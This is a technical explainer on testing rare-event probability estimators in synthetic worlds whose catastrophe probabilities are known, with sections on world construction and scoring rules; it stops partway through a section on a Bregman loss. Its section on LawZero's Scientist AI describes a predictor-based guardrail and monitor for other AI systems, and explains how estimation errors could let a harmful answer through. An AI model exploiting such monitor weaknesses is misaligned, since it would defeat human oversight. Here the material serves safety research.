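# Testing rare-event estimators in synthetic worlds whose catastrophe probabilities are known

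## Why small probabilities are tested in artificial worlds

Rare-event estimation means putting a probability on something that seldom or never happens, such as a reactor meltdown, a death in a routine operation or a destructive act by an AI system. People act on these estimates but can rarely check them. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a disaster at a plant below one in a million per day. Confirming this by watching the plant would take about three million days without a disaster, or about 8,200 years.

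The figure follows from the chance of never seeing an event that has probability $p$ on each of $N$ independent trials, which is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small $p$ the expression is close to $e^{-pN}$, and $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05, so the bound is about $3/N$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A hundred operations without a death bring the 95% upper bound on the death rate down only to about 3%. The formula also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is a strong assumption for a plant over 8,200 years.

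The same arithmetic applies to road safety. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. They estimated that this would have taken the fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years.

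An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which covers cases where the event has not yet occurred in the data, warns that using a cautious 95% bound in further predictions or decisions can make them worse. For example, if a new operation has had no deaths in 100 patients, the upper bound on its death rate is 3%. Anyone who treats that bound as the actual risk will reject the new operation in favor of an old one with a death rate of 1%, even though none of the new operation's patients has died.

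Waiting also does little to settle a disagreement. If one forecaster puts a daily risk at one in a million and another puts it at one in ten thousand, their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Yet both expect a year to pass without the event, with a probability of 0.9996 by the first estimate and 0.964 by the second.

### The test in four steps

Testers can avoid the wait by using a synthetic world. This is an artificial process, usually a computer program, whose rules the tester writes or chooses so that they can compute the event's true probability. An estimator is any method that outputs a probability for the event, from a statistical formula to a neural network. Some estimators first learn a description of how the world behaves, called a world model, and derive the probabilities of future events from it.

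A plant with two pumps is enough to show the procedure.

1. The tester builds the world. Each pump fails on any given day with probability one in a thousand, independently of the other, and the plant floods if both fail on the same day. The true probability of a flood is therefore one in a million per day.
2. The tester releases data: a log of 10,000 days, without the rules that produced it. The log will contain about twenty pump failures and, 99 times out of 100, no flood.
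3. The tester collects the estimator's probability for a flood.
4. The tester compares it with one in a million.

An estimator that only counts floods has little evidence to use. It can return zero, or the bound of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times too high. From the same log, an estimator with a world model can calculate how often each pump fails, find no sign that one failure causes the other, multiply the two rates and usually come within a factor of two of the truth. The tester can see how far off each estimate is without waiting for a flood. In worlds too complicated for a calculation by hand, the tester may have to obtain the true probability by simulation. The number used in scoring is then a reference probability, which has its own error.

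*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports a test of this form on seven current language models. In one family of questions, the world contains a claim and one to three sources reporting on it, some careful and some careless. The model receives the reports and each source's record of past accuracy, and a separate prompt asks for the probability that the claim is true. Potash computed the correct answer by going through every combination the rules allow. He measured errors in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. Across this family and two others with a hidden cause to infer, the average error ranged from 0.34 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the true probability is 50%, these errors are about 8 and 17 percentage points.

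None of these events was rare. Potash kept only questions whose true answer lay between 0.1 and 0.9, and he treated any answer below 0.01 as 0.01 when computing log-odds. Answers of "one in a hundred" and "one in a million" therefore get the same log-odds score. The study carries out all four steps cleanly, but a test of catastrophe estimates needs events many thousands of times less likely and a scoring method that distinguishes between small probabilities.

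### Computing and learning

Researchers use "rare-event estimation" for two tasks. In one, the rules are given and the difficulty is computing what follows from them. In the other, the estimator has to learn the rules from data.

In the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the researcher has a neural network $M$, a distribution $D$ of its inputs, and a detector $C$ that outputs 1 when the network's response would be catastrophic. The task is to compute the probability that $C(M(x)) = 1$ for an input $x$ drawn from $D$. The researcher has full access to all three, but billions of sampled inputs may still not include a single catastrophe. The paper gives an example of how structure could help where sampling cannot. If the detector fires only when a response is extreme in twenty particular directions at once, and each of these has an independent chance of one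 in a hundred, the probability is $10^{-40}$, which is far too small to estimate by sampling.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study a version in which the prompt is fixed too, so the only randomness is in the language model's choice of each token, a word or piece of a word. GPT-2 Small, one of the two models they used, chooses among 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ continuations of just ten tokens. The probability of each one is easy to compute, but there are too many to add up. Plain sampling needs about $1/p$ runs for each expected occurrence of an event with probability $p$. Some events in the study have probabilities around $10^{-9}$, which would require about a billion runs per occurrence. To check their faster method's accuracy, Yang and colleagues had to construct events whose probabilities they could establish independently.

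The learning task can fail in a different way, as Aguilar Martín (2026) shows in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*. He had language models write the rules of board games as computer programs from a description and a sample of randomly played games. A program passed if it reproduced every move in the sample, and a planner then used it to choose moves. In one game he left a tie-break rule out of the description. The rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule could still pass, and it agreed with the real game in at least 98% of the positions that mattered to the planner. The planner won 40.4% of its games with this program, compared with 49.5% in an even match. More examples did not help in any arrangement he tried. The language models encoded the rules in their description and did not infer the missing one.

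If a rule applies in a random game with probability $r$, the chance that a sample of $N$ games never triggers it is $(1-r)^N$, the same expression that gives the $3/N$ bound. For the tie-break rule and a sample of 100 games, this chance is about 8%. For a rule that applies once in a million games, it is 99.99%, so checking 100 games would almost never catch the omission.

A method can therefore succeed at one task and fail at the other. The planner searched correctly, but in the wrong game. Similarly, a perfect calculation on a faulty world model yields a precise but wrong probability. The opposite failure is as easy to produce in the pump world. Suppose an estimator has learned both failure rates exactly, so its model of the plant is correct. If it then estimates the flood risk by simulating 10,000 days, 99 times out of 100 it will find no flood and return a probability of zero.

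Being able to depict an event does not guarantee a sound estimate of its probability either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) makes this point about systems that generate video of possible futures. A user can prompt such a system to show a rare accident, but the prompt determines only which accident appears, not how often it would happen. The paper proposes tying the generator's probabilities to observed rates or to a simulator whose own rates can be justified.

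### The truth and the best available answer

Even an estimator that learns and computes without error may miss the true probability, because the data can be consistent with several possible worlds. Suppose the tester had given both pumps a common power supply, whose failure stops them together, and the supply never failed during the logged days. The true probability of a flood includes floods caused by power failures, but the log contains no direct evidence of such failures.

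A careful reasoner with only the log would have to consider plants with a shared supply and plants without one, and weight each by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the record. The weighted average of the catastrophe probability over all these possibilities is the posterior predictive probability, which is the right estimate given the data and the starting assumptions. The true probability depends on how the plant actually works. The two can differ widely even when the reasoning is correct, and the size of the gap depends on the data and the starting assumptions. A tester who compares an estimator only with the true probability may therefore penalize it for missing something that could not be learned from the log.

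### Scientist AI

The difference matters in practice for AI safety, where some researchers want to use a machine's estimate of harm to decide what an AI system may do. One prominent proposal is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal's current form.

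The central component is the Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the output is 0.05. Training is meant to bring these outputs close to a Bayesian posterior, which starts from a broad range of possible causal accounts of the world, gives simpler ones more initial weight, and reweights them all by how well they explain a fixed body of data. The data separate measured facts from records of what people claimed. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, a restriction Bengio and colleagues intend as a guard against hidden goals.

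A guardrail then uses the Predictor's own estimates of harm. Before an answer goes out, the surrounding software asks how probable some designated harm $H$ is if the answer is released, and how probable it is if the answer is withheld. It withholds the answer when

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha,$$

where $Q$ is the Predictor's probability, logit is the log-odds and $\alpha$ is a threshold that the designers set. The user receives the word "noprediction" instead. In LawZero's illustration, a user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the recipe a 55% chance of working and puts the chance that this answer leads to harm at 30%, and the software withholds it.

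Small probabilities matter because the rule uses differences in log-odds. When harm is unlikely, such a difference is almost exactly the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand counts about as much as a rise from 9% to 50%. If the Predictor estimates that the first rise is a doubling when it is actually tenfold, the guardrail may release an answer it should have blocked. Bengio and colleagues limit this sensitivity by replacing any probability below a small floor with the floor itself, so changes below the floor have no effect. They do not specify the floor's value.

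Under stated assumptions, Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor whose errors line up in a way that lets a serious harm through. The theorem measures that harm by the posterior rather than by the unknown true distribution of events. It does not cover ordinary errors caused by too little data or computing power, and they leave open whether the posterior would reflect the relevant hazards at all.

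A guardrail of this kind can fail at two points. The Predictor may approximate the posterior poorly, or the posterior may itself be far from the truth. Nobody can measure either error in the real world, because the exact posterior takes too much computation and the true probability of a catastrophe is unknown. In a small enough synthetic world, a tester can calculate both the exact posterior and the true probability, and see where the guardrail went wrong. Researchers have already tried guardrails in a simulated bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts.

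No one has yet publicly tested the Predictor itself in this way. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a monitor that would block harmful actions by other AI systems, and Be Giant's article *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now the evidence has to come from other estimators, such as the seven language models in Potash's study. He chose to test them with Scientist AI in mind, but they had none of its training.

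## How to build a world with a known catastrophe probability

The flood probability in the two-pump plant was easy to calculate because the plant had only two parts, which failed independently. Worlds with more parts, hidden conditions or long chains of events need other methods. These methods differ in how small a probability they can handle and how closely the resulting world resembles a real one.

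### Closed formulas

In the simplest worlds, a formula gives the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the daily water level behind a dam follows a normal distribution, and the dam overflows when the level passes a threshold. If the threshold is 4.75 standard deviations above the average, the probability of an overflow is about one in a million per day. At 6 standard deviations, it is about one in a billion. The tester can make overflows as rare as they like by raising the threshold, and the calculated probability has no simulation error.

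Such a world is easy for any estimator that assumes the right distribution. In a log of 10,000 days, the highest level is usually only about four standard deviations above the average. Yet an estimator that fits a bell curve to the log will typically get the one-in-a-billion probability right to within about 30%. The overflow is a more extreme version of an ordinary day, whereas a real disaster may have a cause that doesn't show up in data from ordinary days.

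The failure probabilities that engineers compute typically lie between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-10}$, according to *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020). Engineers often use formulas to check their methods for computing these probabilities. For example, *An energy-based model approach to rare event probability estimation* (2023) starts with an invented contamination problem that has an exact solution. But Beck and Zuev warn in *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) that non-trivial problems usually have no exact solution.

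An event can also be simple to define without having a formula for its probability. One test problem in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) is to estimate the probability that the sum of ten correlated quantities exceeds a threshold, when the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. This probability has no closed formula and needs a numerical method. Known distributions can also be complicated enough to challenge experts. *Modern extreme value statistics for Utopian extremes* (Richards, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that used data from such distributions, set in an imaginary country called Utopia.

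### Enumeration and the three-safeguard world

If a world has a finite number of hidden states, the tester can list them all and add up the probabilities of those in which the catastrophe happens.

A synthetic world can be a plant with three safeguards, where a disaster happens on any day when all three are down. Each safeguard fails independently with probability $q = 0.01$ a day, so independent failures take down all three with probability $q^3 = 10^{-6}$ a day. A hidden common cause, such as a corrupted software update, also disables all three at once with probability $c = 10^{-5}$ a day.

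Each day has four yes-or-no facts: whether the common cause strikes, and whether each safeguard fails on its own. That makes 16 combinations, and nine of them are disasters. In eight of the nine the common cause strikes, and their probabilities add up to $c$. In the ninth it does not strike, but all three safeguards fail separately. The true probability is therefore

$$p = c + (1-c)\,q^3 = 10^{-5} + 0.99999 \times 10^{-6} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

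This is eleven times the probability under independence. The average wait for a disaster is about 250 years instead of 2,700, and the common cause accounts for 91% of disasters.

The common cause barely changes each safeguard's total failure rate, which rises from 0.01 to 0.01001. An estimator with exact values for all three rates would still be too low by a factor of eleven if it multiplied them. The tester can adjust the size of this error by changing $c$. The true probability is $10^{-6}$ without the common cause and about $10^{-4}$ with $c = 10^{-4}$.

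Enumeration works for arbitrarily small probabilities, but only in small worlds. Thirty yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations, and a hundred have about $10^{30}$. Aguilar Martín checked a program for tic-tac-toe against all 5,478 reachable positions. For another of his games, Trike, he counted more than three million positions on a modest board and did not attempt a full check.

In many worlds, a catastrophe may come at the end of a long sequence of steps. Engineers analyze these worlds with probabilistic model checkers, programs that take a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, and compute the chance of ever reaching a given state. The usual algorithm, value iteration, assigns 1 to the catastrophe and 0 to every other state. It then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the average value of the states that can follow it, weighted by the probability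 of moving to each. For about a decade, the tools stopped when the values changed by less than a chosen tolerance. Hartmanns (2021) explains in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* that this does not guarantee an answer within that tolerance of the true probability.

Stopping value iteration when the estimate changes by less than a set tolerance can leave a large error. Suppose a machine has a one-in-ten-million chance of exploding each day and the same chance of being safely retired. The probability that it eventually explodes is 1/2. The first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to $10^{-7}$. If the tolerance is $10^{-6}$, the program stops there, with an estimate five million times too low.

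A newer algorithm, interval iteration, also works downward from 1 and stops only when the upper and lower values are close together. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) provides a version with a computer-checked proof of correctness. For a rare event, the tester has to require a gap that is small relative to the probability itself, because bounds of 0 and $10^{-6}$ are only a millionth apart but allow a probability of either one in a million or one in a trillion.

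Rounding can also make the computed probability wrong. Hartmanns took a small world with a true probability of $1/2 + 10^{-18}$, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to 1/2, and tested whether model checkers would wrongly report it as at most 1/2. Two leading tools, PRISM and Storm, did so in their default settings. Both were correct when they used exact fractions, but this works only for fairly small models because, as *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) notes, the fractions grow very long. Standard arithmetic can store $10^{-18}$ by itself, but calculating it as one minus the probability of staying safe gives exactly zero. Adding up the probabilities of the disaster states directly avoids this.

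### Formulas averaged over hidden conditions

Safeguards can also share a condition that makes failure more likely without making it certain. Suppose there is no common cause, but hot weather raises the failure probability $q$ of all three safeguards together. On a day with a given $q$ they still fail independently, so the chance of a disaster that day is $q^3$. The true probability is the average of this formula over all values of $q$:

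$$p = \int_0^1 q^3 f(q)\,dq,$$

where the density $f(q)$ describes how often each value occurs. If $f(q) = 99(1-q)^{98}$, the average of $q$ is still 0.01, but the integral is about $5.8 \times 10^{-6}$. This is nearly six times the probability with a constant $q$, because the few days with a high $q$ carry most of the risk.

This integral has an exact solution, but for most densities a computer has to evaluate the formula at many closely spaced values of $q$ and add up the results. This method can handle very small probabilities because no disaster has to occur during the calculation. But the work grows quickly with the number of hidden conditions. A grid with a hundred values for each of six conditions has $10^{12}$ points. With more than a few conditions, testers usually draw the conditions at random and average the formula over the draws.

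Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) do something similar in *The Neural Testbed*, where each world is a neural network with random weights. The network takes two numbers and outputs the probability of each of two labels, so the true probabilities for any single input are known exactly. Only the averages over many inputs and networks come from simulation. A setting called temperature controls how noisy the labels are. The testbed measures prediction in general and was not designed for rare events.

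A synthetic world can include real data. In *Deep Probability Estimation*, Liu, Kaku and colleagues (2022) used photographs of faces from a public dataset that records each person's age. They invented a disease whose risk depends on age, then used that risk to draw at random who caught it. In the scenario with the lowest risks, the probability is age divided by 250, so a 50-year-old has a 20% risk. A tester could make the disease as rare as needed by increasing the divisor. The photographs have the complexity of real data, but the risk comes from a simple formula. A face also does not reveal a person's exact age, so even an ideal estimator would not recover the assigned risk exactly.

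### Brute-force simulation

The most general approach is to run the world $N$ times and count the catastrophes. Let $I_i$ equal 1 if the catastrophe happens in run $i$ and 0 otherwise. The reference probability is the average

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i.$$

Since $I_i$ is always 0 or 1, its square equals itself, and its variance is $p - p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $N$ independent runs divides the variance by $N$. The standard error is the square root of the result, and dividing it by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

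$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}.$$

For small $p$, the relative standard error of an estimate from $N$ runs is close to $1/\sqrt{Np}$, where $Np$ is the expected number of catastrophes. Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires about 100 catastrophes, or $100/p$ runs. In the three-safeguard world, that means about nine million simulated days, which a laptop can run in seconds. At $p = 10^{-9}$, it means about $10^{11}$ runs. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-2 Small takes 0.0046 seconds to write ten tokens on one graphics processor. At that speed, $10^{11}$ ten-token runs would take about 15 years.

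A 10% error in the reference probability is harmless when estimators are wrong by factors of ten, but it is too large for ranking two estimators that are both within 5% of the truth. When a simulation produces very few catastrophes, it is also hard to estimate the reference error from their count. For example, 100,000 simulated days of the three-safeguard world contain 1.1 catastrophes on average, but a third of such simulations contain none and would give a reference probability of zero.

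Brute force works for a world of any complexity, as long as the tester can run it enough times. The computation this takes varies across the benchmark problems in *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021). One problem has only two random inputs and a failure probability of about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$. Estimating that probability with a 10% error by counting failures would take roughly 760 million runs, which is feasible for a simple formula. Two other problems use finite-element models, which divide a structure into many small pieces and compute the forces on each, so every run takes far more computation.

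Faster methods steer a simulation toward failure and then correct for the steering. Beck and Zuev review several of them. A tester can use one to produce the reference probability, but then needs a separate reason to trust it, especially if the estimator being tested works similarly.

### Events with cheap reference values

Yang and colleagues used trained language models as their worlds and needed reference probabilities for more than 300 events, so they chose events whose probabilities were practical to calculate. In most of these events, a particular token appears somewhere in a text of fixed length.

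Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Yang and colleagues let the model write normally and added up the target token's probability at each position, stopping if the target appeared. For a text $y$ of $L$ tokens and a target $v$, the sum is

$$Z = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbf{1}\{v \notin y_{<\ell}\},$$

where $y_{<\ell}$ is the text before position $\ell$, and the last factor is 1 if the target has not yet appeared and 0 if it has.

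The average of $Z$ over many runs approaches the probability of the event. A token can first appear at only one position, so the event's probability is the sum, over positions, of the chance that the token first appears there. Each term in the formula is that chance given the text so far.

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the target's probability is $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at the first position, $5 \times 10^{-9}$ at the second and $10^{-9}$ at the third. If the target never appears, plain counting records zero, while this method records their sum, $8 \times 10^{-9}$. Every run therefore contributes information, and the same runs provide reference values for every token in the vocabulary.

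The table gives the rarest event that Yang and colleagues report in six of their settings.

| Event | World | Runs | Reference probability | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One token appears | GPT-2 Small, 50 tokens | 1,024,000 | $3.97 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.74% |
| One token appears | Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,024,000 | $1.08 \times 10^{-9}$ | 1.32% |
| Three tokens appear in a set order | 10 tokens | 512,000 | $1.25 \times 10^{-6}$ | 7.16% |
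| Three tokens appear in any order | 10 tokens | 512,000 | $3.72 \times 10^{-6}$ | 9.17% |
| Profanity score above 0.999 | GPT-2 Small, 10 tokens | 512,000 | $8.59 \times 10^{-5}$ | 15.07% |
| Profanity score above 0.999 | Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 512,000 | $6.25 \times 10^{-5}$ | 17.68% |

Plain counting would need about 4.6 trillion runs to match the precision in the first row. The advantage over counting shrinks when the event requires three tokens, because a run contributes only if two of them have already appeared. Yang and colleagues had to use plain counting for the profanity score, and the 15% error for GPT-2 Small corresponds to about 44 occurrences in 512,000 runs.

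A reference value can be too low even when its standard error is small. For example, the model might write a certain phrase once in a hundred million runs, after which the target token has a 50% chance of appearing. This path would add $5 \times 10^{-9}$ to the event's probability, more than the entire reference value in the first row. A sample of a million runs would have a 99% chance of missing the phrase, and its standard error would then not reflect the missing probability. Nothing suggests that this happened in the study, but the calculation cannot rule it out.

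The appearance of a token is also very different from a catastrophe. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe constructing events that are realistic, rare and verifiable as a research topic of its own. They kept the test from becoming too easy by requiring the methods being tested to base their estimates on whether the event occurred in each run, without the shortcut used for the reference values.

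### A rare rule in a simulator

Testers can also take a working simulator and add a rule that seldom applies. In Aguilar Martín's board game, a tie-break rule applies only when a game reaches a limit on the number of moves, so raising the limit makes the rule rarer. In 3,000 random games at each setting, the rule decided 34% of games with a limit of 25 moves and 0.67% with a limit of 140. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a simulated cart hits a wall in between 0.24% and 32% of random runs, depending on the wall's position.

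These rates come from counting games, so they have sampling error. The 0.67% figure is based on a count of about 20 games, which gives it a relative standard error of 22%. For a rule with a one-in-a-million rate, getting that error down to 10% would take 100 million games.

A tester could avoid the counting by making the rule apply whenever a random number falls below, say, $10^{-9}$. The probability would then be exact and as small as the tester wanted, but the event would come without warning or cause. With a limit on moves, an estimator might learn something from other data, such as how often games run long.

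If the world contains an agent, the probability of catastrophe also depends on how the agent behaves, so it is undefined until the tester specifies the agent. When Aguilar Martín raised the move limit from 30 to 100, the share of games that reached it fell from 44% to 7% with random play but rose from 18% to 28% between competent players.

It can also be hard to find a rule that rarely decides random games but strongly affects skilled play. Aguilar Martín tried several rules in Connect Four. Every rule that strongly affected skilled play also decided at least 12% of random games, and a rule that never decided a random game had no effect on skilled play. He found his tie-break rule only after looking for a game that skilled and random players play very differently. Its success as a trap is therefore evidence that such traps can exist, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

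### An existing model as the world

In climate science, testers can use an existing model that was built for another purpose. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) describes "perfect model" experiments, in which a climate model stands in for the Earth. The estimator receives only the model's present-day data and has to predict the model's response to new influences, such as higher greenhouse gas levels. The climate model's own output then serves as the truth.

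The same approach can test methods for extreme weather. *On the attribution of weather events to climate change* (2023) divides a long simulation of the preindustrial climate into 18 segments of 98 years, to match the length of a real temperature record. An analyst can fit a curve to one segment as if it were the only record, then repeat the fit on another segment to see how much the answer changes.

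The 18 segments add up to 1,764 years. In that time, a once-in-a-century heat wave would occur about 18 times, leaving an error of 24% in its estimated probability even if every year were independent. A once-in-10,000-years heat wave would probably not occur. To measure an annual probability of one in a million to within 10%, the tester would have to simulate 100 million years. *Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models* (2017) proposes an algorithm that reaches rarer heat waves than direct simulation can, but a tester who uses it depends on a rare-event method for the reference value.

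A climate model contains interactions that the tester never thought of, which makes it a more demanding test than a plant with three safeguards. Those interactions also make errors harder to explain. If an estimator is wrong by a factor of eleven in the three-safeguard world, the tester knows exactly which mechanism it missed, but finding the reason in a climate model may take a research project. The known probability is also true only of the model, where heat waves may be more or less common than on Earth.

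### What to settle before releasing data

Besides knowing the true probability, the tester must decide what data to release. That choice can make the catastrophe probability in the three-safeguard world easy or nearly impossible to estimate. As in the pump world, an estimator without a log of each safeguard's failures can only count disasters. If the log also records each time the common cause occurs, and is long enough, the estimator can measure the main source of risk directly.

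In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a survival game so that a text description of each moment contains everything needed to compute what can happen next. The learner receives these descriptions from only one playthrough, with no rewards and no account of the rules. Random play would have ended too soon to show most of the game's mechanics, so the researchers had a language model explore the game, and this choice of explorer determined which parts of the world the data covered.

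A tester can produce as much data as they like from a generated world, and Osband and colleagues used training sets of several sizes. They also point out that developers who repeatedly tune their methods on a fixed dataset may fit its quirks. A tester with a generator can draw new worlds for each evaluation.

The tester must also decide whether to allow the catastrophe to appear in the data. A 10,000-day log of the three-safeguard world has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, so discarding the logs that do contain one changes little. A million-day log has only about a one in 60,000 chance of containing none. If the tester selected such a log and the estimator did not account for the selection, the data would justify an estimate far below the true daily risk of $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$.

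A tester who leaves to chance whether a missing rule decides any of the sample games should record what each sample contained. Aguilar Martín ran 20 trials in which a language model received incomplete rules and 40 sample games. In ten of the samples, the missing rule decided no game, and nine of the resulting programs passed his check. None of the programs from the other ten samples passed. Without a record of the samples, this difference might have looked like inconsistency in the language model.

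Leaving the rules out of the prompt may not withhold them from a language model, because it may have learned them in training. When Aguilar Martín gave no rules for a larger version of tic-tac-toe, two of five attempts still produced a correct program, which he attributes to recall. For his main experiments he chose a chess-like game published in October 2025, after the August cutoff of GPT-5.4's training data, and confirmed that the model could not state the game's rules. *ClimateBench v2.0* similarly excludes any system trained on the test models' output for the test period.

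The best possible answer also depends on what the estimator is told about the rules. Suppose it is given a 10,000-day log without a disaster and the rate at which each safeguard fails on its own. If the tester also says that the safeguards are independent, the right answer is $10^{-6}$. If the tester instead says that there is a 50% chance that a common cause with a daily probability of $10^{-5}$ exists, the quiet log lowers that chance only to 47.5%. The right answer is then about $5.8 \times 10^{-6}$, which is roughly half the true probability in the world with the common cause and nearly six times that in the world without it.

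## How to score an estimate against a tiny true probability

Suppose the true probability of a flood is one in a million per day and an estimator returns zero. The absolute error is only $10^{-6}$, which looks almost perfect. An estimate of one in 100,000 at least allows for floods, but its absolute error is nine times as large and its squared error is 81 times as large.

With squared error, the most common events in a test also determine the result. A 10% error on an event with a probability of one in a hundred adds as much squared error as answering zero for a million separate one-in-a-million events. Wu and Hilton (2024) avoided squared error in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* because it would be extremely small for an estimate of $10^{-10}$ when the truth is $10^{-100}$.

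### Orders of magnitude

The error can instead be measured as a ratio. If $p$ is the true probability and $q$ is the estimate, the error in orders of magnitude is $\log_{10}(q/p)$. An estimate ten times too high has an error of +1, one a thousand times too low has an error of −3, and an estimate of zero has an error of −∞. For small probabilities, the log-odds errors in Potash's study measure the same thing in different units.

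This error is easy to interpret, but ranking estimators by its square can reward the wrong answer when the data leave the truth uncertain. After the quiet log in the three-safeguard world, the right answer was $5.8 \times 10^{-6}$, the weighted average of $10^{-6}$ and $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. But the expected squared error in orders of magnitude is lowest at $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$, which comes from averaging their logarithms with the same weights. The gap can be much larger. If the truth were equally likely to be $10^{-9}$ or $10^{-3}$, the expected squared error would be lowest at one in a million, while the right answer would be one in two thousand.

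A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by giving their honest probability. Wu and Hilton report squared error in orders of magnitude only for completeness and note that it is not proper.

A proper scoring rule can still be useless for tiny probabilities. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) lists the Brier score and the logarithmic score among the most widely used proper rules for yes-or-no events. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecast is $q$ and the true probability is $p$, the Brier score on average exceeds the best achievable score by exactly $(q-p)^2$, which is squared error again.

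### Kullback-Leibler divergence

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster pays $-\ln q$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the amount by which the average payment exceeds that of a forecaster who knows $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

It is zero only when $q = p$. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used it to score language models against exact calculated probabilities, on questions such as whether an invented company would default on its debts.

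When both probabilities are small, the second term is close to $q - p$. Writing $r$ for the ratio $q/p$, the divergence is then approximately

$$p\,(r - 1 - \ln r).$$

At $p = 10^{-6}$, an estimate ten times too high raises the expected penalty by $6.7 \times 10^{-6}$, since $10 - 1 - \ln 10 \approx 6.7$. An estimate ten times too low raises it by $1.4 \times 10^{-6}$, and one a thousand times too low raises it by $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$, which is still less than the tenfold overestimate does. The overestimate adds a small penalty every day without a flood, while the underestimate adds a large penalty only on the rare day of a flood, and that penalty grows with just the logarithm of the error.

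This leniency becomes extreme for very small probabilities. *EVA (2023) Conference Data Challenge*, by Rohrbeck, Simpson and Tawn, describes using the divergence to score the contest set in Utopia, where one true probability was $8.4 \times 10^{-23}$. An answer of $10^{-40}$, almost 18 orders of magnitude too low, would have received about the same penalty as an answer 45 times too high. The penalty is also proportional to $p$, so when the organizers added the scores for this event and another with probability $5.4 \times 10^{-25}$, the same relative error counted about 155 times as much for the first event. Dividing each score by $p$ would remove that imbalance.

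The leniency does not extend to an estimate of exactly zero, which receives an infinite penalty. Some statisticians consider this too harsh. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) defends the penalty, arguing that a forecaster should not give zero probability to something possible, and recommends the logarithmic score for rare events such as droughts in the UK.

The tester can compute the divergence only because they know $p$. If they had to score forecasters on outcomes, then until the first flood, a forecaster who answered zero would score better than one who gave the true probability. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, discuss a general version of this problem, which is that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution of outcomes from one that is wrong about the extremes. They prove that using several rules together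 does not help.

### Itakura-Saito loss

Wu and Hilton chose a loss that reverses the asymmetry. They based it on a measure that Itakura and Saito published in 1968 in work on telephone speech:

$$D_{\mathrm{IS}}(p, q) = \frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

The loss is now 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, and 992 for a thousandfold underestimate. It is proper, and it depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $q$, so the same relative error gives the same loss for all events. Overestimates get small losses. Calling a one-in-a-million event certain gives a loss of 12.8, about the same as underestimating its probability by a factor of 17.

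The loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and several of the tested methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate $x$ with $ax^c + b$ and chose the three constants to minimize the loss. To limit overfitting, they scored each event with constants fitted to the other events.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that this correction uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in deployment. The correction can also hide a serious fault, since a method whose estimates were always ten times too low would get a perfect score once $a$ was set to 10.

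### Shifted-Power Bregman loss

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the scorer set the asymmetry. For a single event, it is

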